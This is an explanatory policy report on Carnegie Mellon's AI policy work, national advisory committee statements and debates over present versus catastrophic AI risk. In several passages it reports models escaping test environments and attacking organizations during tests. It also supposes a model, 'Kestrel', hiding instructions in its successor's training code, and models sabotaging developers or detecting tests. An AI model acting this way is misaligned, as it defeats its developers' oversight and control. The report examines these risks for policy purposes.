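The researchers first explained how the tool works with a set of "onboarding" cards. Then they showed the comics and asked what could help the person in each story, using a third set of cards to suggest remedies. The 22 participants were 11 people who had been homeless, 8 frontline workers and 3 policy advocates. Each group met separately so that people could speak freely.

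Participants knew things that would be hard to learn from the county's records. One man avoided emergency rooms because he couldn't afford them, so his record made him look healthier than he was. Another had come from a different county, and the tool had no history for him. Workers described clients who stayed away from psychiatric hospitals after traumatic experiences there. One worker suggested counting visits to street medical teams, which already keep records and treat many people who avoid hospitals.

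Workers were also finding ways around the tool. Some took time to draw out a history of abuse that a client had at first denied, brought up doubtful scores at regular case meetings or referred people to other services. A few had written their own questionnaire. These efforts may help individual clients, but they don't create more beds. If a skilled caseworker gets one client a higher score, someone with a busier caseworker may drop down the list. Several participants thought the real problem was the shortage of shelters, staff or jobs, which no change to the tool would solve.

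The study is good evidence that people without technical training can find specific faults in an AI system and suggest sensible fixes. It is weaker evidence that the cards improved participants' understanding, because the researchers relied on self-reports and had no comparison group. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they had little power over how the county designed and used the tool, and they report no change to it.

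The project has had more success with new software. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CommunityAI*, the project won money from the National Science Foundation, and Shen's team worked with a New Jersey mental health nonprofit on a chatbot called PeerCoPilot. Support workers can use it to plan with their clients and check which benefits those clients qualify for. The nonprofit had a say during development, when software is much easier to change than after a county has used it for three years. The university doesn't report whether clients are better off.

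### A guide for voters

In February 2024, Heidari and London tried to reach a much larger audience with a short guide to AI in election campaigns. They wrote it with Kathleen Carley, who directs a Carnegie Mellon center that studies online disinformation. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) presented the guide as a warning that foreign adversaries and others could use generative AI to mislead voters on an unprecedented scale.

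Carnegie Mellon University's *A Responsible Voter's Guide to Generative AI in Political Campaigning* advises people to pause and check the source of shocking content, ask candidates how their campaigns use AI, and send their representatives a letter supporting stronger regulation. Checking shocking content is sensible but won't catch a fake that looks ordinary, such as a false notice about polling hours. The guide also wrongly lists hate speech as an exception to the First Amendment's protection of political speech. US courts recognize no such general exception.

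The disaster many people feared didn't happen that year. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that older sources of influence had mattered far more than generative AI in the 2024 elections. The guide can't be credited for this, because nobody measured whether its readers got better at spotting fakes or changed their behavior.

Simon and Altay published their review in July 2025, too early to cover the 2026 midterm campaigns, so its reassuring conclusion may not hold for those elections.

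### Do ethics programs change anything?

Critics of university ethics programs often argue that companies pay for them to improve their reputations, and that officials consult the public to make a decision look fair after they have already made it. These critics could cite some examples from Carnegie Mellon. The accounting and consulting firm PwC helped fund both London and Heidari's theory and the Failure Cards. At the 2025 conference, K&L Gates's own government affairs counselor, the former congressman Mike Doyle, led the panel on government policy. When someone asked whether money might lead AI companies to behave unethically, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton answered that "good governance is actually just good business", but added that industry shouldn't do the work alone.

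None of this shows that donors changed anyone's conclusions. London and Heidari discuss platforms that profit from users' attention and AI companies that rely on poorly paid workers as possible cases of exploitation. A permanent endowment also limits the donor's leverage. Donations are more likely to affect which subjects researchers choose. General criticism of an industry does little harm to a law firm donor, while a study of how law firms help AI companies avoid regulation might drive away its clients. The closest example Snyder describes is a talk by a K&L Gates director on lawyers' duties when they use AI themselves.

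The complaint about consultation is stronger, and Heidari partly shares it. Technical.ly reported that at the launch of the Responsible AI initiative, she called participatory methods "limited in scope" because developers often ask for advice from communities they have no relationship with. The Failure Cards team did better on this point, since local service providers had brought their concerns to the researchers, but the county kept all the power to decide.

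The people an algorithm affects have sometimes helped to end its use. State officials fought to keep an algorithm called RUGS, but gave it up after the people it had harmed, their lawyers and the press campaigned against it and a state court ruled against it (Johnson, 2024). People in that position need to know what data a system uses and why its answer about them is wrong, and the Failure Cards can help them find out. But officials can ignore a workshop's proposals, unlike a court ruling. A county could partly fix this by promising to respond publicly to each proposal, starting with the one about street medical records, and to explain any refusal.

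## How much attention catastrophic risk receives

Carnegie Mellon's policy units typically study problems that hurt identifiable people through systems already in use, such as missing medical records. The Block Center's seed fund is the clearest measure of how often researchers also study catastrophic risk, because the center publishes a short description of each project.

### Sorting the seed projects

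The Block Center lists 62 projects, including the 2026–2027 round. The table places each project in a single group, based on the main question in its description. The hotel project whose title appears twice is counted twice. A project is grouped under catastrophic risk if its description mentions extinction, mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or an AI-assisted attack that could cause any of these.

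| Main subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Jobs, skills and working conditions | 15 |
| Testing, fairness and public oversight of AI | 11 |
| How people work with AI and respond to its advice | 9 |
| Algorithms in government and social services | 8 |
| Health, science and education | 8 |
| Household finances, markets, transport and energy | 6 |
| Elections, sentencing and local communities | 5 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 |

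Several projects could reasonably go in a different group. A study of bias in hiring software, for example, could go under jobs or under fairness. Regrouping them would not change the count of zero for catastrophic risk. But more than a third of the projects aren't about AI, so it is fairer to say none of the roughly 40 that are.

Three projects come closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Beibei Li's project is about whether a more diverse red team finds more of a system's risks. That could matter for any kind of risk, but the project description mentions only safety and fairness in general. Norman Sadeh's project adapts "threat modeling" from privacy engineering to AI. A threat model is a list, made in advance, of the ways a system could fail or be abused, with a defense for each. In the current round, Motahhare Eslami and Maarten Sap are studying AI "delegates" that act and communicate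 on a person's behalf, including how well people supervise them over time. Supervision is central to keeping control of powerful AI, but this project is about workplaces and social life. Even if all three counted as work on catastrophic risk, they would make up about 8% of the AI projects.

The other projects in the current round are less related to catastrophic risk. One team will test how chatbots that flatter their users affect decisions about investing, shopping and public policy, in a study of about 1,500 people, according to the Block Center. Another will help Pennsylvania communities write model ordinances for data centers.

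A one-paragraph description can leave out much of what a study found. The description of Particip-AI, a survey about which AI systems to build, gives therapy apps as its example of a dilemma, but 17 respondents brought up human extinction. The count therefore measures what the center funded and how it presented the work, and could miss some of what the researchers learned.

The size of the grants partly explains why none went to work on catastrophic risk. A professor with $50,000 and a year to produce something useful to policymakers tends to pick a problem with data and a willing partner. But the same money could pay for a legal study of who in Pennsylvania's government could order a dangerous AI system shut down, or for an exercise in which officials practice responding to one. The list includes only winning proposals, so it can't show whether the center turned down ideas like these or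 never received any.

### Copyright, privacy and recommendation algorithms

The center's other recent policy work is also about present harms. In February 2025, the US Copyright Office published *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, to which Rahul Telang and Michael D. Smith of Heinz College contributed. According to the Block Center's *Public Policy Reports*, the report identifies the main economic questions that AI raises for copyright and offers a framework for bringing economic research into the debate. One question might be whether novelists write less when a model can imitate them cheaply. The report is mostly a research agenda, so its usefulness depends on whether economists answer the questions.

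In 2026 the center began a series of Tech Policy Forums, starting with privacy. In its summary of that event, the Block Center reports five findings:

- Weak online privacy results from choices about design and business models, and technology doesn't make it inevitable.
- The "notice and consent" system, in which a company publishes a privacy policy and treats a click as agreement, doesn't work. People don't read or understand the policies, and manipulative designs push them to agree.
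- Researchers have measured the economic cost of privacy rules much better than the harm done without them.
- The current system expects individuals to protect themselves against companies that can easily outmaneuver them.
- AI makes all of this worse, especially AI agents.

The center mainly recommends moving responsibility from individuals to institutions. Companies would have to collect less data and accept limits on reusing it, regardless of what users had agreed to. Large platforms and AI developers might become "information fiduciaries", with a legal duty to act in users' best interests, much as lawyers must for their clients. The center also wants to ban manipulative designs and require impact assessments for AI systems that rely on personal data.

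All twelve panelists listed with the summary were affiliated with universities. Their agreement is good evidence of what many privacy scholars think, but nobody from a technology company was on a panel to argue that the rules would cost too much or make products worse.

The finding on agents comes closest to catastrophic risk. The center expects agents to greatly increase how much data companies collect and what they infer from it, and thinks existing rules are inadequate for machines that act on people's behalf. It wants limits on the decisions an agent can make about personal data without the user's oversight. Suppose an assistant looking for cheaper health insurance sends its user's medical history to six insurers. The privacy problem is that the insurers now have the records, but a researcher worried about loss of control would care more that the assistant took a serious step nobody had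 approved. Requiring the user's approval would help with both problems, but the forum argued for it only on privacy grounds.

The second forum, held in Washington on September 29, 2026, covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, products and videos people see. Ananya Sen of Heinz College led it. The Block Center's *Tech Policy Forum* (2026) lists panels on political discourse, on competition and platform power, and on young users. The center wanted to bring policymakers the latest evidence and start identifying practical policies. It has since published a synthesis, which it describes on its home page as what regulators should know about how these algorithms influence behavior.

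Seventeen days before the forum, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, described a frenzy of headlines about AI safety at the time. The center had already announced the forum in early August, so it would be unfair to read its subject as a reply to the essay or a refusal to reply. The first forum's page, the Block Center's *Tech Policy Forum*, also presents privacy as groundwork for later forums on AI governance, which could include catastrophic risk, though the center hasn't said they will.

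The Block Center has also hosted a conversation about how AI, automation and digital platforms shift power among markets, communities and democratic institutions. Kirsten Martin questioned Congressman Chris Deluzio and Jonathan Kanter, the former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department. Some researchers fear that people could gradually lose control as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI systems. The conversation approached that subject through competition policy, with questions about how to protect people from large technology firms.

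### What Krishnan's committee told the White House

Serving on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) brought Krishnan, one of the units' leaders, much closer to the debate over extinction. Congress created the committee to advise the President, and it first met in May 2022. Its 23 members in 2024 included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, a labor federation's technology director and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) points out that the committee's legal duties include advising on "progress toward artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match or outperform people at an extremely wide range of tasks.

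In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with many prominent researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). That October, NAIAC responded to this kind of argument in two sentences in *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), writing that arguments about existential risk should not "detract from the necessity" of addressing existing risks, or "crowd out" attention to AI's benefits.

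The committee didn't say whether it thought AI could cause extinction. A person could agree with both statements, just as a health department can run its clinics while preparing for a pandemic. The two priorities conflict only when money, staff or time runs short, and in that case the committee protected only work on existing risks. It didn't call for protecting work on existential risks as well.

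It also gave no evidence of any crowding out. Seven months later, the same committee cited an estimate that only 2% of AI research was about safety, and research on extinction would be a fraction of that. The members may have been thinking of newspapers and hearings, where extinction was much more prominent in 2023 than it was in research.

Two months before the statement, the committee's AI Futures working group held a public hearing on AI's future risks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential researchers in modern AI and a signer of the extinction statement, sent the group a two-page submission. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement*, accepted that AI could be worth enormous sums, but only if governments dealt with its risks, from discrimination to loss of control. He expected misuse to threaten democracy and national security directly within one to three years. He thought loss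 of control, with existential risk, might follow "in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty".

The committee published its findings from the hearing that October, in NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023). Many of Bengio's recommendations have a counterpart there, usually in a milder form:

| Bengio's submission, August 2023 | Closest passage in the committee's findings, October 2023 |
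|---|---|
| Loss of control could come in as little as five years | Experts disagree about the type, timing and likelihood of long-term risks |
| Adopt flexible national rules quickly, then an international agreement | Experts suggest flexible rules, and perhaps licensing for some systems |
| Open research on safety, and classified research on stopping "rogue AIs" | Open and classified research, including on accidental loss of control |
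| A network of nonprofit labs in several democracies, funded mostly by governments | Collaboration among research institutes in different countries |
| Talk to China first | Work with various nations, including some beyond traditional US allies |

The submission may not have been the source, since other experts had made similar proposals and the findings cite Bengio's Senate testimony. The committee weakened the most specific advice, which was to start with China, more than the rest.

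The committee warned that AI could bring catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act unpredictably. But it put social media that polarizes its users in the same category, explaining that many of these risks are ordinary ones taken to an extreme. That may be true of political disinformation, but a category that includes both polarization and biological weapons is little help to a president deciding which to prepare for first.

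Some of the evidence behind the warning was thin. For its passage on AI acting unpredictably as it grows more capable, the committee cited a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics and trends, although it had more serious arguments on file. Larsen (2023), of the Center for AI Policy, which works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, wrote to the committee that same month with concerns about what AI might do within three to ten years. Still, the findings report some strong measures that experts had suggested, such as "kill switches" for rogue systems and safety standards that high-risk products would have to meet before launch.

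Neither October document was a formal recommendation. NAIAC's *Archived Information* (2025) classes both as "non-decisional" and lists them separately from 19 documents that make recommendations to the government. None of those 19 titles mentions catastrophic or existential risk. Several of the 19 documents cover subjects that Carnegie Mellon's units know well, including procurement, the NIST framework, AI literacy and incident reporting.

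Bengio's forecast about misuse has held up fairly well. The three years ended in August 2026. According to Hendrix, the news in one week that September included reports that Houthi forces had used Anthropic's AI to try to build ballistic missiles and that the company had blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons. It's hard to know how far these attempts would have gotten without AI, but they are the kind of threat Bengio described. His forecast about loss of control is harder to judge because the earliest date was August 2028 and he gave no probability. The models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 make that forecast easier to take seriously, though their developers regained control.

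### A wide definition of safety

NAIAC returned to the subject in May 2024 with formal recommendations. Its *AI Safety* (2024) drew on 15 outside experts, including Heidari and Vincent Conitzer from Carnegie Mellon. Heidari described the lack of agreed standards for red teaming. Conitzer is a computer scientist who directs a laboratory on cooperative AI in a department outside the six units. The committee cited him on the danger of people trusting algorithms too much and on the use of language models for phishing.

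The committee decided that "AI safety" should cover weak and powerful systems, near-term and long-term risks, and harms ranging from discrimination to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It also argued that nobody can judge safety by examining a model alone, because a model can work as designed and still do damage depending on who uses it or how an organization relies on it. The committee compared this to Chernobyl and the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, where bad management contributed along with bad engineering.

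According to a survey the committee cited, 86% of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do, and the rest covered how people interact with it or how it affects society. The committee wanted the government to pay for more of the second kind. AIMSEC takes a similar approach, which includes field tests with real users. The committee's argument also benefits researchers like those at Heinz College, who are better placed to study caseworkers than the inner workings of a frontier model.

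The committee wrote that the evidence on catastrophic risk was, "for now, largely speculative". It attributed this view to two of its outside experts, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. That was a fair description in May 2024, when most of the evidence came from arguments and small laboratory tests. It would need revising now, since AI models have attacked real organizations during tests that went wrong. There is still no example of AI causing mass death, but evidence of that kind would come too late to help the victims.

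The committee recommended that the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had launched the previous November, work on the whole range of risks, because focusing on any single one would give an incomplete picture. The advice makes sense for a new agency that could easily have copied the priorities of the AI companies it was meant to test.

A wide definition of safety has a drawback that the committee didn't discuss. Suppose an agency has $10 million for safety research and can choose between 20 studies of biased software, each likely to give a clear answer within a year, and one long study of whether models hide what they can do. It could spend everything on the 20 studies and truthfully report that all its money went to safety. To prevent that, the committee would have had to set a share for each kind of risk, or at least a minimum for the worst ones, and it did neither.

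None of these documents shows what Krishnan thinks. The committee named six members who contributed to the 2024 findings, all from its Safety, Trust, and Rights working group, and Krishnan wasn't among them. A quorum of the committee approved the text, but the document doesn't record how each member voted. The 2023 findings came from the AI Futures group but don't list its members. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also belonged to the committee, and its October statement doesn't show that he considered extinction a distraction.

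Krishnan's own testimony is better evidence. In September 2023, a month before the committee's two-sentence statement, he asked Congress for a response team to deal with biological and chemical weapons as well as ordinary AI failures. He evidently took misuse on that scale seriously enough to raise it with senators. The testimony doesn't show what he thought about AI systems escaping human control.

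### Heidari and the International AI Safety Report

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, covers extreme risks in much more detail than anything the committee produced. Bengio chaired it, and the Block Center lists Heidari as a contributor. Its 96 experts reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks) and on ways to make it safer, but left policy decisions to governments.

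They sorted the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes fake images, hacking and biological weapons made with the help of AI. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread use and include job losses, threats to privacy and the concentration of AI development in a few companies and countries. The first two groups therefore include both present harms and catastrophic risks, which suits Heidari's interests better than a report only on extinction would.

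The experts reported that new models could write step-by-step instructions for producing known pathogens and toxins and supply knowledge that is hard to find online. They were much less sure that this would let a beginner make a biological weapon, because making one also takes equipment and practical skill.

The experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time wasn't capable enough to cause loss of control, but they disagreed sharply about the following years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but so severe that it deserved attention anyway. Policymakers don't have to settle that disagreement before acting. A 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people has an expected toll of 10 million deaths, so even a reader who thinks the pessimists are probably wrong has a reason to fund research and safeguards. That argument depends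 on a defensible estimate of the probability, though, and the experts didn't offer one.

The Block Center doesn't say which parts of the report Heidari worked on, and the 96 experts involved don't each have to agree with every page. Still, Heidari, one of the ethics initiative's two leaders, has helped assess evidence that includes extreme risks. The center also treats the subject as part of its affiliates' policy work by listing the report among its publications, though its seed fund has not yet supported a project on it.

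### Statements by individuals

Individual members have addressed catastrophic risk differently in public. London and Heidari's 2023 paper discusses catastrophes only briefly. Zico Kolter, an AIMSEC faculty member, warned of them more directly at the 2025 ethics conference.

Kolter has also had more power to act on such worries than anyone else connected with the units. OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024, and he became chair of its safety and security committee, which can delay a model's release until the company addresses the committee's concerns. The Block Center's memos and the national committee's recommendations had no comparable authority. But a company gave Kolter this authority because of technical expertise he developed mostly outside the policy units, so it is weak evidence of the units' own priorities.

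The research subjects of Ghani, Martin and Luca are a poor guide to their views on extinction, superintelligence or the 2026 calls to slow down. An economist who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone might still study online reviews, because data are available and the economist has something to add. Another might choose the same subject because talk of extinction seems absurd.

In the news coverage that September, one Carnegie Mellon professor took a position on the calls to slow down. CBS News' Pittsburgh station interviewed the professor for *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026). According to the headline, the professor thought that AI really could go rogue but that the dire warnings were misplaced. These opinions are compatible, since someone can expect AI agents to break into computer networks without expecting them to end humanity.

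CBS introduces the professor only as a specialist in AI security. Most of the university's security researchers work outside the six units, although AIMSEC's faculty includes a few. The interview shows that at least one expert on campus rejected the companies' most alarming predictions, but it can't be counted as the view of the Block Center, Heinz College or any of the other units.

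## Does work on present harms reduce catastrophic risk?

A study of hiring software or housing lists could help prevent a catastrophe even if nobody who worked on it had that aim. It would do so most directly by building skills and institutions needed to address both present harms and catastrophic risk.

### Tools that serve both aims

A state agency whose staff had spent five years buying and checking ordinary AI would be far better prepared to decide whether a frontier model should help run the power grid than one that had never bought anything more complicated than a payroll system. Its staff would know how to read a test report and notice when a vendor dodges a question, and its lawyers would have written AI contracts before, all of which is experience an agency couldn't gain in the week after an accident.

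Research methods can also carry over from present harms to catastrophic risk. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, gives the example of interpretability in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Researchers worried about social harms built models whose reasoning people could follow, and interpretability research has since expanded to include looking inside advanced models for signs of danger.

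Some of the rules that AI companies now propose for themselves also resemble the units' proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, would have developers publish regular reports on their overall risks and engage at least one qualified outsider to review them. Krishnan had asked for something similar in 2023 for software used in hiring and health care. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI, which builds better AI again), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Krishnan's testimony did not propose anything like the speed limits.

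The institutions around testing carry over to catastrophic risk much more than the tests themselves do. An auditor who checks hiring software for bias by comparing thousands of applicants can't use that method to find out whether a model would sabotage its developer, especially if the model detects signs of a test.

Even good tests need enough people to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models, to evaluate models before their release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If five companies each submitted two models and CAISI had time to evaluate only four of the ten, the other six could be released without a finished evaluation. AIMSEC could help by developing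 faster tests and training people to run them. This is probably the clearest link between the units' current work and catastrophic risk.

### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh makes a bolder argument, which is that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. People usually picture a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one extremely capable system does enormous damage quickly. In the "accumulative" version, less capable systems do the damage over many years:

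1. Many AI systems each cause limited harm in different parts of society.
2. The harm spreads, because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another.
3. The harms make each other worse, and society gets worse at repairing them.
4. Eventually a shock that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her main scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made sensible public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and hackers break into networks through smart mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust what they read, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

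The harms in this scenario closely match the units' research subjects. If Kasirzadeh is right, the count of zero seed projects on catastrophic risk is misleading, because a study of privacy or job loss might also be work on catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically examines each link in the usual argument for a decisive catastrophe, from an intelligence explosion to a superintelligence with lethal aims. Someone who rejected every link could still worry about an accumulative catastrophe.

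Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had argued more modestly in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that present AI harms could make other existential risks worse. Misinformation might, for instance, lead people to refuse a vaccine during an engineered pandemic. Their claim is easier to defend because AI would only have to weaken the response to a disaster that something else had started.

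Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that modern societies depend on one another much more, as COVID-19 showed. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that regulators could watch for warning signs across different fields, as financial regulators do. The COVID-19 example is only partly convincing, because the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

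Whether work on present harms reduces catastrophic risk depends heavily on how well societies repair damage. Suppose AI does 10 points of damage to a country's institutions each year, and courts, newspapers, unions and regulators repair 20% of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 50 points, where yearly repairs equal yearly damage. If those institutions weaken and repair only 10%, the total starts rising toward 100. If the country collapses at 80 points, it would do so in the ninth year after the repair rate fell.

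If researchers cut the yearly damage by a tenth, to 9 points, the country would still collapse, but in the fourteenth year. Raising the repair rate from 10% to 13% would prevent the collapse. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the units' most valuable work on accumulative risk may be helping people notice and correct mistakes, such as by giving them a real way to appeal a housing score. Making one product slightly fairer would matter less, although the five-year delay could be useful.

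Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. In the scenario, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people organize, strike and vote. Some evidence supports this objection. Hotel workers won limits on new technology from Marriott, and AI became an issue in the 2026 midterms. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

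Opposition doesn't guarantee safety, though. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Fear of what AI is about to do could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

### When institutions no longer need people

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different slow route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want. An employer that keeps human staff out of loyalty may lose business to one that doesn't. Workers without wages also have less money for lawyers or political campaigns, so losses in one area weaken people in others, until they can't get their influence back.

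Governments funded by oil are a partial precedent, because they can often ignore citizens more easily than governments that depend on taxes. With advanced AI, almost any government might be in that position.

Kulveit's scenario requires neither an AI rebellion nor a collapse. The power grid fails in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but in Kulveit's it might run better than ever. An economist looking only for signs of distress could therefore miss the problem. The share of government revenue that comes from wages might be a better warning sign than economic growth.

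*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that handing decisions to AI becomes an existential concern only when people permanently lose the means to change goals, rules and authority. For example, a city that lets software write its bus timetable has lost nothing permanent if the council can still overrule it. But the council's authority is weaker if nobody at the city can plan a bus route anymore, because staff couldn't replace a timetable the council rejected.

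Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, raised two objections to Kulveit's argument. The first was that a few people would end up with the power, because shareholders would still own the companies that AI ran. Humans would then lose less control overall, but this would do little for everyone else. The second was that if each AI system reliably did what its user wanted, people could ask it what was about to go wrong and how to stop it. One reader replied that an obedient assistant might also respect a person's wish not to think about the problem.

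*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on AI agents and liability, offers the simpler reply that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. That protection is strong while governments respect elections. Kulveit's argument is a reason to doubt that they always would, because a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would risk less by ignoring them.

If this argument is right, the units' work on jobs is relevant to catastrophic risk, though some of it is much more relevant than the rest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection against this kind of risk would have to come after companies have built the AI, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people can meet their needs. Retraining helps people find their next job but does nothing about who has power once there are few jobs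 left.

Forlizzi's work with the hotel union comes closer to the problem because it aims to give workers a say while employers still need them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. That would give unions and legislators some time to secure lasting rights. But in September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Faster progress would leave less time to win those rights.

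### A model that never goes on sale

Most of the measures the units recommend apply when somebody buys an AI system or uses it on the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says companies often remove safeguards from these internal versions so that they comply with any request, and let them do things customers' chatbots can't, such as start training runs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that some kinds of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside customers' use than through use inside the company.

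A hypothetical company builds a model called Kestrel and gives it only to its 4,000 employees. Kestrel writes most of the company's code and helps design its successor. Three things could go wrong. An employee, or a thief who copied the model, could use it to make a biological weapon (misuse). Kestrel could hide instructions in the code that trains its successor (loss of control). Or executives could hand it one decision after another until they couldn't run the company without it, while competitors did the same to keep up (slow erosion).

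The table shows what each instrument could do if it worked as intended.

| Instrument | Misuse | Loss of control | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Nothing, because nobody buys Kestrel | Nothing, for the same reason | Could keep officials in charge at agencies that buy its successors |
| Data documentation | Could reveal dangerous training data, if the rule covers unreleased models | Little, because a list of data doesn't reveal a model's aims | Little |
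| Validation report | Nothing, unless the rule covers internal research | Nothing, unless the rule covers internal research | Could check later products used in fields such as hiring |
| Incident team | Could limit the damage, if somebody reports the theft or attack | Could help others avoid a second case, but not prevent the first | Could spot a pattern in many small failures |
| Testing network | Could fix software that an attacker might target, but not stop a biological weapon | Could fix software that Kestrel might attack | Could make public services harder to disrupt |
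| Retraining | Nothing | Nothing | Helps displaced workers while other jobs exist |

The testing network has an advantage over the others because part of it works without the developer's help. A hospital that fixes a flaw in its software is safer from every attacker that would have used that flaw, including an unknown model. The network could also test Kestrel itself, but only if the developer agreed or the law required it.

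Extending validation reports to internal models would fill some of the gaps. But Kwon and Casper warn that companies can change internal systems continuously, without the pauses that come with a public release. The company might have retrained Kestrel by the time an auditor signed a report on it.

An agency could also go further and refuse to buy anything from a developer that didn't let outsiders examine its internal models. Ghani didn't propose this to the Senate, though it would fit his view that the government should set its terms before it buys. The threat might be weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to sell agencies access for almost nothing. Losing large military contracts would probably worry a company more.

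Some laws already go further than the units' instruments. Kwon and Casper found that California and New York both require summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But neither state can independently verify what companies report, and the laws don't define key terms, such as how "extensively" a company must use a model. A proposed federal law called for tests of whether models might escape human control, but regulators could enforce it only once a company released the model to outsiders.

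Evaluators inside the company could see Kestrel at work, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun to let some in. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Someone has to decide who chooses the evaluators, who can fire them and what they may publish. The units know a lot about this kind of problem, and similar questions come up when a county hires a reviewer for its housing tool.

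Timing may be harder, because a Block Center seed project lasts 12 months, while Amodei's November proposals include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. To influence a decision made in that time, researchers would have to agree on the tests and the rules for stopping beforehand.

### Competition for attention

Many critics think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee in Britain said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract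 policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee still thought catastrophe was possible.

The critics' argument depends on several steps being true. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype, hype brings investment, and investment draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT impressed people. It takes another version more seriously, accepting that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could certainly distract from present harms.

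The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines and opening lines came from real news items, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Everyone then rated various effects of AI.

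The table compares people who read about existential threats with those who read nothing. The earlier results for capability are from February, and those for likelihood and impact are from May.

| What participants rated | Change in the earlier study | Change in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
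| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

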